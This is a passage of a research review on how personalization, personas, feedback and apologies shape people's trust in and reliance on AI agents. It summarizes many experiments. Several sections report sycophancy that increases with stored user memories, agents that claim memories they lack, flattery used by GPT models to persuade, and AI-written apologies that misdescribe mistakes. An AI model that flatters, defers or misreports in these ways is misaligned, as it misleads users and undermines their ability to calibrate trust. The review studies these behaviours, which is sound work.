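These results conflict less than they seem to because the competence scale, despite its name, measured whether people saw the assistant as honest, unbiased and "of integrity". Someone can doubt that an advocate is impartial and still find its arguments convincing. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that people who know more about AI may overrate their ability to judge its advice.

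But self-rated familiarity may reflect confidence more than knowledge. In 2025, Stephanie Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with objective tests and found that people with lower scores were more receptive to AI. The flood-barrier result is a reason not to assume that people who call themselves AI-literate will resist an agent's advice, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people rely on it more.

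### Earlier evidence on trust and persuasion

In 2006, Sherrie Komiak and Izak Benbasat found that personalization increased users' emotional trust in online recommendation agents and their trust in the agents' competence. According to Yazan and colleagues, trust rose in that study when the personalization matched what users wanted in a product. It is reasonable to trust a shopping agent more when it finds products that fit a customer's requirements, because it is doing its job better. The flood-barrier assistant, by contrast, changed only how it framed its arguments.

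*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use language models for emotional support. People who found the model more personalized trusted it more. But the survey measured both at one time, so the trust may have come first. People who already trust a model may tell it more about themselves and get more tailored replies.

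Studies of political persuasion have produced mixed results on whether tailoring works. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had its opponent's demographic details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were about 80% higher than with a human debater. That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people without personalization.

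In a much larger study, also from 2025, with about 77,000 participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had little effect compared with the choice of model, its training and the persuasive strategy in its instructions. Hause Lin and colleagues found something similar. In their first three experiments, the chatbot tailored its answers to people's stated political preferences, and personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. But those experiments had no group with untailored answers. When a fourth experiment added one, the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

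### Arguments built on the user's own life

Tailoring changed decisions in an experiment on investment advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymized drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that were about equally good investments. They also rotated the AI's ranking through all six possible orders, so it did not depend on the participant.

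For half the participants, every reply connected the argument to a fact about their life, such as their job, income or household. Separately, the AI adapted its writing style to the personality of half the participants. The evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

When the AI tailored its arguments to participants' lives, 59% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. Participants who received tailored arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking and rated its influence on them higher, at 5.2 out of 7 compared with 4.5. But they didn't rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so measuring only trust would not have revealed the effect. Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings or trust.

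However, participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's favourite by almost exactly the same amount with and without tailoring. When options are this close, a small shift in preference can reverse their order without changing what someone would do with their money. The task also had no correct answer, as in the flood-barrier experiment.

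The two experiments' results may differ because the personal details were more relevant in one than in the other. Someone's income and household affect how much investment risk they can afford, while a gardening analogy is irrelevant to how much a city should set aside. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which explanations that fitted people's own criteria for a decision made them agree more with AI advice in two of three tasks. The experiments also differed in subject, stakes and length of conversation, so relevance is only a plausible explanation.

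### Matching personality, opinions and values

People's trust in an AI depends much more on whether it agrees with their opinions than on whether its personality resembles theirs. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5 for up to five minutes. The researchers randomly made the model extroverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against a proposal such as higher taxes for the rich.

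People trusted the model more and found it more competent when it shared their opinion. The correlation between supporting a proposal and trusting the model was 0.29 when the model argued for the proposal and −0.24 when it argued against it. Matching the model's personality to the user's had no such benefit. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model equally, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

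People found a model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this change may be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which would look like movement towards a disagreeing model. Even so, the trust scores don't reliably show which model changed people's minds.

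Smaller studies find a slight benefit from matching an agent's personality to the user's. In *Vibe Check* (2025), the closeness of the match explained an additional 2.5% of the variation in trust. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that compatibility between an assistant and its user appeared most clearly in ratings of trust and willingness to delegate. But people with similar personalities didn't always prefer the same assistant, so a company couldn't use a personality test to choose the right one for each user.

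An agent can also share a user's values but recommend something different. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people, who completed a questionnaire about their values and considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each person saw three AI advisors. One recommended the option that fit the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons that didn't match the person's values, and the third gave reasons that matched but recommended a different option.

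Participants chose to ask the advisor that shared their reasons but not their preferred option 40% of the time, and the one that shared both 31% of the time. They may have wanted a challenge from someone who cared about the same things. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do, so some participants may have agreed with the advisor that was supposed to disagree with them.

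Participants didn't always delegate, even when an advisor shared their values. They refused all three advisors 12% of the time when choosing one to consult about a new task, and 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them. When they did let an advisor act, they chose the three about equally often. These were hypothetical choices. No advisor conflicted with both the person's reasons and their preferred option, so the study doesn't show how matched advisors compare with a completely mismatched one.

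### Memory and use over days

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested personalization over a longer period in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them.

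People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or see it as more competent or useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated use mattered more than personalization. After the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalization. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off.

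At the end, participants had to find alternative uses for a household object with suggestions from an AI, some of which were impossible. On average, the memory group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the group without personalization (p = 0.027) and 0.12 more impossible ones, which wasn't a significant difference. If both estimates were accurate, memory would have reduced under-reliance with little increase in over-reliance. But the result for plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis, and the 95% confidence interval for impossible ones runs from about −0.27 to +0.51, so memory may have increased acceptance of both kinds equally.

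Memory can also make the agent's answers worse. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models about personal dilemmas, with and without information from these conversations, and measured how often the models avoided telling users they had done something wrong.

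| Model | Change in sycophancy with a stored user profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change |

Some of this may come from the presence of any earlier text, since Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9% more sycophantic even after invented conversations unrelated to the user. GPT-5.1's results show that a stored profile doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

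The way an agent stores memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which extract notes from conversations for later use. The models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they read the earlier conversations directly, and the extraction step substantially increased the sycophancy. A note may preserve a user's mistaken belief but leave out the discussion that cast doubt on it.

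*PersistBench* (2026) tests how models use long-term memories. The notes that prompt sycophancy in this test record a user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise. For example, a model may defer to a false claim because its notes describe the user as an expert. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes a different failure, in which an agent confirms a memory it doesn't have. The agent then seems attentive to the user, even though its answer isn't based on stored information.

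Memory could raise trust by helping an agent learn what its user wants to hear. Jain and colleagues found that models reflected users' political views more, but only when they could accurately infer those views from past conversations. Eder and colleagues found that people trust models that share their opinions. The sycophancy tests measured models' replies but not whether users relied on them.

### Better answers and the appearance of fit

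An agent can use personal details to improve its answer, mention them to the user, or both. Suppose a user faces the earlier delegation decision, where doing the task alone is worth 40 and delegating is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 85% of the time. The agent succeeds 80% of the time without the user's details and 88% if it uses them well. The user assumes the success rate is 88% whenever the agent mentions their details.

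| Uses the details | Mentions the details | Believed success rate | Actual success rate | User's choice | Value obtained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 | Delegate | 52 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 | 0.88 | Work alone | 40 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 0.88 | 0.80 | Delegate | 20 | 20 |
| No | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | Work alone | 40 | 0 |

Users rely too little on an agent that uses their details without telling them, because they don't know that it has improved. They rely too much on one that mentions their details without using them. The investment adviser did this when it told people how its ranking suited their lives, although the researchers had assigned the ranking in advance.

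An experiment could separate the two effects by giving an agent tasks with known right answers and varying both whether it uses personal details and whether it mentions them. Users can try a rough version by asking for the same advice with a different age or income. If the recommendation stays the same, those details probably had little effect on it, however often the agent mentioned them.

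## When does a persona make people rely on an agent too little?

A user who refuses a good agent can lose as much as one who trusts a bad agent. In the earlier delegation example, a user loses 40 per task by refusing an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the same as by delegating to one that succeeds 75% of the time. The loss from refusing is easier to overlook because nobody sees what the agent would have produced.

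A persona can make people rely on an agent too little if it makes the agent hedge too much or seem inauthentic. Inauthenticity may be why one humanlike design lowered trust in Japan. A persona can also raise expectations that the agent doesn't meet, or make a failure feel like a personal wrong. But people also stop relying on machines that have no persona, and that reaction is the baseline for judging a persona's effect.

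### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, based on details from their applications. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 361 people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. The first three groups also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

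The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, and people's by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's forecasts and $1.38 by choosing their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't.

The researchers found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They also found it when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the effect. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the human and the model forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, and the difference was significant in three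 of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

People seem to have judged the model's errors more harshly than human ones. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it in all four of these experiments, while seeing a human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and its forecasts were then far off, but it was a mistake to switch to a forecaster whose errors were larger.

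Participants in these experiments learned the true result after every forecast. People in Jones and colleagues' experiment got no such feedback, and they often kept believing a chatbot that was always wrong. Algorithm aversion is therefore more likely after an obvious failure, such as booking the wrong flight, than after an error users may not notice, such as a wrong historical date.

Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

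### Algorithm appreciation

People often prefer an algorithm's advice when they haven't seen it fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds" and settles on 153 gives the advice a weight of 50%.

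In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, which was one pound off the true weight. On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The algorithm label also made people move further toward advice about the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

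The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. But seeing errors doesn't always reverse the preference. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement they would use instead. When Logg and colleagues let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgement.

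The type of task may matter too. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research showing that people hesitate to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data from one of the medical papers and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. Telling people an algorithm's record may therefore reassure them more than letting them watch its errors one by one, even if both show that the algorithm is better than the human.

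People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, people should move about halfway towards one person's estimate and almost all the way towards an average of 314. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% towards the algorithm's, so the shortfall was larger with the algorithm even though they relied on it more.

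Experts can be especially reluctant to take advice. Logg and colleagues also gave forecasting questions to 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than members of the public did.

### Promising too much

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested how describing an agent as more or less competent affects what people think of it. They told participants that a travel-booking bot was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". Participants then used the bot to choose flights and a hotel. The bot was really a hired customer-support worker who searched a fixed database and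 didn't know which description the participant had seen.

A separate group of 80 people each read one of the descriptions and, without using the bot, rated how willing they would be to try it. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales.

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try the bot (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
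| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues explain the reversal with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how it differs from what they expected. The same service pleasantly surprised people who expected a toddler and seemed less impressive to those who expected a professional.

A modest description puts people off before they have tried the agent, and an ambitious one can put them off afterwards, so both can lead to under-reliance. The "toddler" got high ratings from people who had to use it as part of an experiment, but many of them might never have tried it in real life.

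Describing a bot a little more modestly may not help much either. In a further experiment with five descriptions, from "toddler" to "trained professional", willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional. It didn't differ significantly among the four descriptions other than "toddler". Each description had only about 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured whether people intended to keep using the bot, not whether they did.

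Khadpe and colleagues suggest describing the agent as competent to attract users, then lowering their expectations once the conversation begins, but they didn't test this. It might be better to state precisely what the agent can do, for example that it can book flights but can't change them. Users would then know which tasks to hand over, which they can't learn from "toddler" or "professional".

More recent evidence also suggests that people react less strongly to an agent's errors when it makes modest claims. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, a small experiment with 31 people, Gall and Stanton (2024) found that participants accepted more recommendations from humanlike agents with a low rank. This fits Warren and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's errors reduced trust in it more when they were labeled high-confidence.

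### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

A name and a face can raise people's expectations of an agent even if it never explicitly claims to be competent. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic et al., 2022) tested what happens when angry customers meet a humanlike chatbot that doesn't solve their problem. In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. For half of them, the scenario added delays and unhelpful phone calls to make them angry. All the participants then used either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and said "I". Both followed the same script and ended by promising that a representative would be in touch.

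Angry customers gave Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, 2.09 stars out of five, compared with 2.58 for the plain version. Customers in the neutral scenario rated Jamie slightly higher than the plain version (3.44 against 3.16), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. In a separate experiment, sad customers were more satisfied with the humanlike chatbot, so the problem seems specific to anger.

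Another experiment measured expectations before the chat and opinions afterwards. People expected Jamie to be more effective than the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale) but afterwards rated the two about equally effective, so Jamie fell further short of expectations. Angry customers were also less willing to buy the camera after talking to Jamie than after talking to the plain chatbot (2.73 against 3.57). Crolic and colleagues argue that everyone notices the shortfall but angry people are more inclined to punish it. Their test of that difference wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that Jamie inflated expectations is stronger than the evidence that angry people punish the shortfall more.

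Two findings suggest how to avoid the problem. When the chatbot clearly solved the problem, angry customers rated the company about equally whether or not the chatbot seemed human. When it didn't, a warning beforehand not to "get your hopes too high" had a similar effect:

| Chatbot | Company rating without the warning | Company rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| Humanlike | 3.90 | 4.32 |

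The warning removed the disadvantage of the humanlike version. But customers who used the plain chatbot without a warning still rated the company highest, so for angry customers it may be simpler not to give the chatbot a face.

The researchers also analysed 34,639 rated conversations with a telecom company's chatbot, which had a name and a cartoon face. Angry customers who used its name more often were less satisfied, while customers who showed no anger were about equally satisfied however often they used it. These data can't show what caused what, since a customer may start using the name in exasperation after the chatbot has failed.

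These measures all concern satisfaction and purchases, so they suggest under-reliance but don't directly show it. The chatbots were also limited, and in the experiments customers chose many of their answers from menus. Crolic and colleagues expected the effect to fade once chatbots could meet people's expectations, which they didn't think would happen soon. Today's language models converse far better, but a fluent agent that isn't allowed to issue a refund could still disappoint an angry customer, perhaps more than a menu-based chatbot would.

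### Failure as betrayal

INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* describes a model in which people interpret an AI's failure differently depending on its perceived agency, meaning how far it seems to think, plan and make its own choices. The more agency people see, the more their trust depends on the AI itself rather than on the people who designed it, and the more a failure feels like a betrayal. People dislike being betrayed, so they may avoid relying on an AI that seems able to betray them, even if it fails no more often than a plain one.

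In this model, a name and a voice can increase trust by making the AI seem capable and well-meaning, but they can also reduce it by making betrayal seem possible. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger in a particular case, so a company can't decide from the model alone whether to add a name.

*When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) found that observers attributed more agency to a robot when its failure seemed to come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. They also held it more responsible, though this effect was smaller. But they felt and behaved differently towards the robots than people do towards humans in such cases, so blaming a robot may not feel the same as being betrayed by a person.

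### Trust that survives errors

Humanlike agents can also keep people's trust for longer. In three experiments, *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents broke down less easily, especially when people were more uncertain.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), a later replication, tested whether humanlikeness protects trust when an agent's advice gets worse. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was protected. Humanlikeness may therefore protect trust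 only in some settings.

Whether such resistance is good depends on the agent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on its first task, and the user doesn't know whether it is a good agent (95% success rate) or a poor one (70%). The table uses the values from the delegation example.

| Agent | Value per task if the user stops delegating | Value per task if the user continues |
|---|---|---|
| Good (95%) | 40 | 80 |
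| Poor (70%) | 40 | −20 |

Continuing to use an agent is worthwhile only if it has at least a 60% chance of being good. If 960 of every 1,000 agents are good, about 48 good agents and 12 poor ones will fail their first task. An agent that has just failed therefore has an 80% chance of being good, and the user should keep using it. If only 800 are good, about 40 good agents and 60 poor ones will fail, so the chance is 40% and the user should stop.

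A face doesn't change how often an agent is right. If it makes users more forgiving, they are more likely to keep relying on a good agent after a rare mistake, but also on a poor agent after a typical one. De Visser and colleagues tested agents whose advice was getting worse, so the resistance to losing trust that they found mostly created a risk of over-reliance. The same resistance would have helped people in the 2015 forecasting experiments, who abandoned a model that was still better than the alternative.

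These results may be compatible with those on angry customers. A customer who contacts a company about a broken camera wants one problem solved and may arrive angry, while participants in the resilience experiments received advice repeatedly and watched it get worse. The research on angry customers also measured satisfaction, while the resilience experiments measured trust. An angry customer could rate Jamie badly and still believe what it said about delivery times.

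### Apologies and explanations

An agent can also try to win back trust after a mistake. When de Visser and colleagues had their agents do this in a humanlike way, the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared. How an agent responds to a mistake may therefore matter more than how human it looks.

The explanation an agent gives for a failure also matters. In an experiment by Kox (2025), a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Saying it had failed to detect the threat restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while saying it had chosen the fastest route restored only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners, so people seem to see a failure as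 a bad choice even when the agent isn't humanlike.

Expressing regret can also help an agent regain trust. In an earlier experiment with a team game, an artificial teammate failed to spot an approaching enemy, and trust recovered significantly only when its apology included regret. The recovery was stronger when the apology also explained the failure.

These experiments used agents with prearranged behaviour. A language model can write a new apology for every mistake and call the mistake an honest error, whether or not it was. If such apologies work as well as those in the experiments, they will restore trust in unreliable agents as easily as in reliable ones.

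A useful explanation helps the user see when the agent is likely to fail again. For example, if an agent says it misread an invoice because the date was in American format, the user has a reason to check similar invoices and keep delegating the rest. An apology that only expresses regret doesn't help in this way, and *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* points out that an agent's appearance doesn't either.

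## Do people correct their trust with experience?

People can correct even a badly misleading impression of an agent within about fifty tasks if they learn immediately whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, repeated use corrects very little. The main experiments varied an agent's accuracy or stated confidence but not its name, face or warmth. A wrong expectation that comes from a friendly voice might be harder to change.

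### Learning to read a misleading agent

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn how an AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage, and participants judged whether the AI was right. They saw the result immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how confidence related to accuracy.

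The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
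| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the last ten rounds they accepted only 19%, along with 92% of its right answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious overall. People learned to judge the underconfident AI just as well, which means experience can correct under-reliance too.

The reversed AI was much harder to learn because it was more likely to be right when it sounded unsure. Of the people who used it, 44% failed to learn, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds correctly. Fewer than 15% failed with the other versions. Most people who failed ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, while those who learned took an unsure tone as a sign that the AI was right.

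Real agents would be harder to learn about, because this AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 97% of the time. The first three versions would score above 0.99 on Tao and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The language models discussed earlier scored at most 0.84.

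### How one answer changes the next judgement

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that has two parts. Baseline trust, b, is the user's general tendency to believe the AI. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how much the user's belief changes with the AI's stated confidence. If the AI states confidence s, the user's estimate u of the chance that it is right follows from

log(u / (1 − u)) = b + w × log(s / (1 − s))

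log(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds of s, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Someone who trusted the AI exactly as much as its stated confidence would have b = 0 and w = 1. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI's stated confidence was 50%, they thought it was about 65% likely to be right.

After each answer, the user compares the estimate with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − u, is the prediction error, and it changes both parts of the model:

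new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − u)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − u) × log(s / (1 − s))

Suppose the overconfident AI says it is 70% sure, which is a log-odds of 0.85. The user's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.18, or an estimate of 77%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.77. With this AI, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, which gives

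new b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25

new w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66

The next time the AI says 70%, the user's estimate is 69%. A right answer would have raised the estimate only from 77% to 79%, because the user already expected it and the prediction error would have been small.

People need to see more than one mistake to correct their trust in this AI, because only about a quarter of the answers it marked 70% were right. Over the 50 rounds, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9. At that level, people see an answer marked 50% as only 13% likely to be right.

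Under the model, if a friendly voice only raises trust at the start, its effect should fade as the user sees more results. If it also makes the user learn less from each error, the effect could last much longer. In experiments, de Visser and colleagues found that trust in humanlike agents broke down less easily, which hints at the second possibility. Li and Steyvers didn't test either one.

### With and without feedback

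An agent's explanations might help people notice that it is unreliable, or might keep them from noticing. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested whether it could change the participant's mind. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for in each conversation.

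For each of the 420 students in the third experiment, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

| Form of advice | Feedback after each question | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
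|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students learned from feedback how reliable the AI had been. Without it, there was no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness (48% versus 38%) between an AI that had always been wrong and one that had always been right.

The 67% also measures over-reliance, because these students gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Learning to trust the AI in general didn't help them recognise that this answer was wrong. Deferring to the AI was still fairly reasonable, because they had just seen it get four questions right, and participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

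People were easier to persuade when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, students had little confidence in their answer to the last question. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of students, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

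Students without feedback did resist many of the false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they didn't become warier of the AI. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer, but may need confirmation from someone else before they conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

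These experiments may understate how well people learn in ordinary use, because they included only five short conversations and didn't pay participants for correct answers. The AI also deliberately argued for false answers, and an agent's unintentional mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

### Human advisers and flattery

In the fourth experiment, 263 people received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which, and all of them got feedback. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%.

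People trusted the AI before it had a track record. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them, compared with 50% for human advisers. Its track record then made a large difference. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which weren't significantly different.

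We can learn little about human experts from this comparison, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whatever answer the researchers gave them, and they sometimes explained a correct answer badly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. So people may have been responding more to the AI's arguments than to a belief that AI gives better advice.

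Jones and colleagues also found that when the AI's first message contained flattery, its odds of persuading the person were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the person had opened the conversation. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. Flattery also can't be the main reason for the AI's success, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive on the same questions even though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments.

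### One agent, several tasks

Many people use the same agent for emails, travel plans and tax questions, so their experience with one task may affect what they expect of it on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated agent for three tasks, with ten rounds of each. The agent was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the agent answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the agent would be right next time.

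People who ended one task with a higher estimate also tended to start the next with a higher one, by 3 to 4 points for every 10. Some of this probably reflects differences between people, since someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates on every task. In comparisons of each person only with themselves, the link was close to zero, but each person changed tasks only twice, which is too few for a strong test.

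The agent's actual accuracy on the previous task gives a cleaner estimate, because task order was random. People who had just finished the task where the agent was 90% accurate started the next one about 5 points higher than people who had just finished the task where it was 30% accurate. Experience therefore seems to carry over to the next task, but only modestly.

A modest shift in a user's estimate of the agent's success rate can still change a decision. In the earlier delegation decision, delegating is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 85% of the time. Suppose a user expects it to succeed on 82% of contracts, and good experiences with emails raise this estimate to 87%, so they start delegating contracts. If the agent really succeeds on 60% of them, the user loses 100 per contract on average compared with doing the work themselves. Bad experiences with spreadsheets could also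 lower their estimate for translations from 88% to 83%, so they stop delegating those. If the agent really succeeds on 95% of translations, the user loses 40 on average for each one they don't delegate.

Users may find it hard to learn what an agent is good at. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives a theoretical example of the harm this can do. A model that can answer multivariable calculus questions but not simpler single-variable ones may do worse in practice than a model that can answer neither. People who see the first model solve the harder problems will trust it with the easier ones, whereas they would soon give up on the weaker model.

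People in Biswas and colleagues' experiment also revised their estimates too little. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It treats the user's starting belief as if it came from S earlier answers:

new belief = (S × starting belief + right answers seen) / (S + all answers seen)

Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 and then sees the agent get 3 out of 10 answers right should end at (7 + 3) / 20 = 50%. On average, people moved about half as far as the rule implied, which would leave this person at 60%. The agent's true success rate is 30%, so even someone who followed the rule exactly would still overestimate it after ten rounds.

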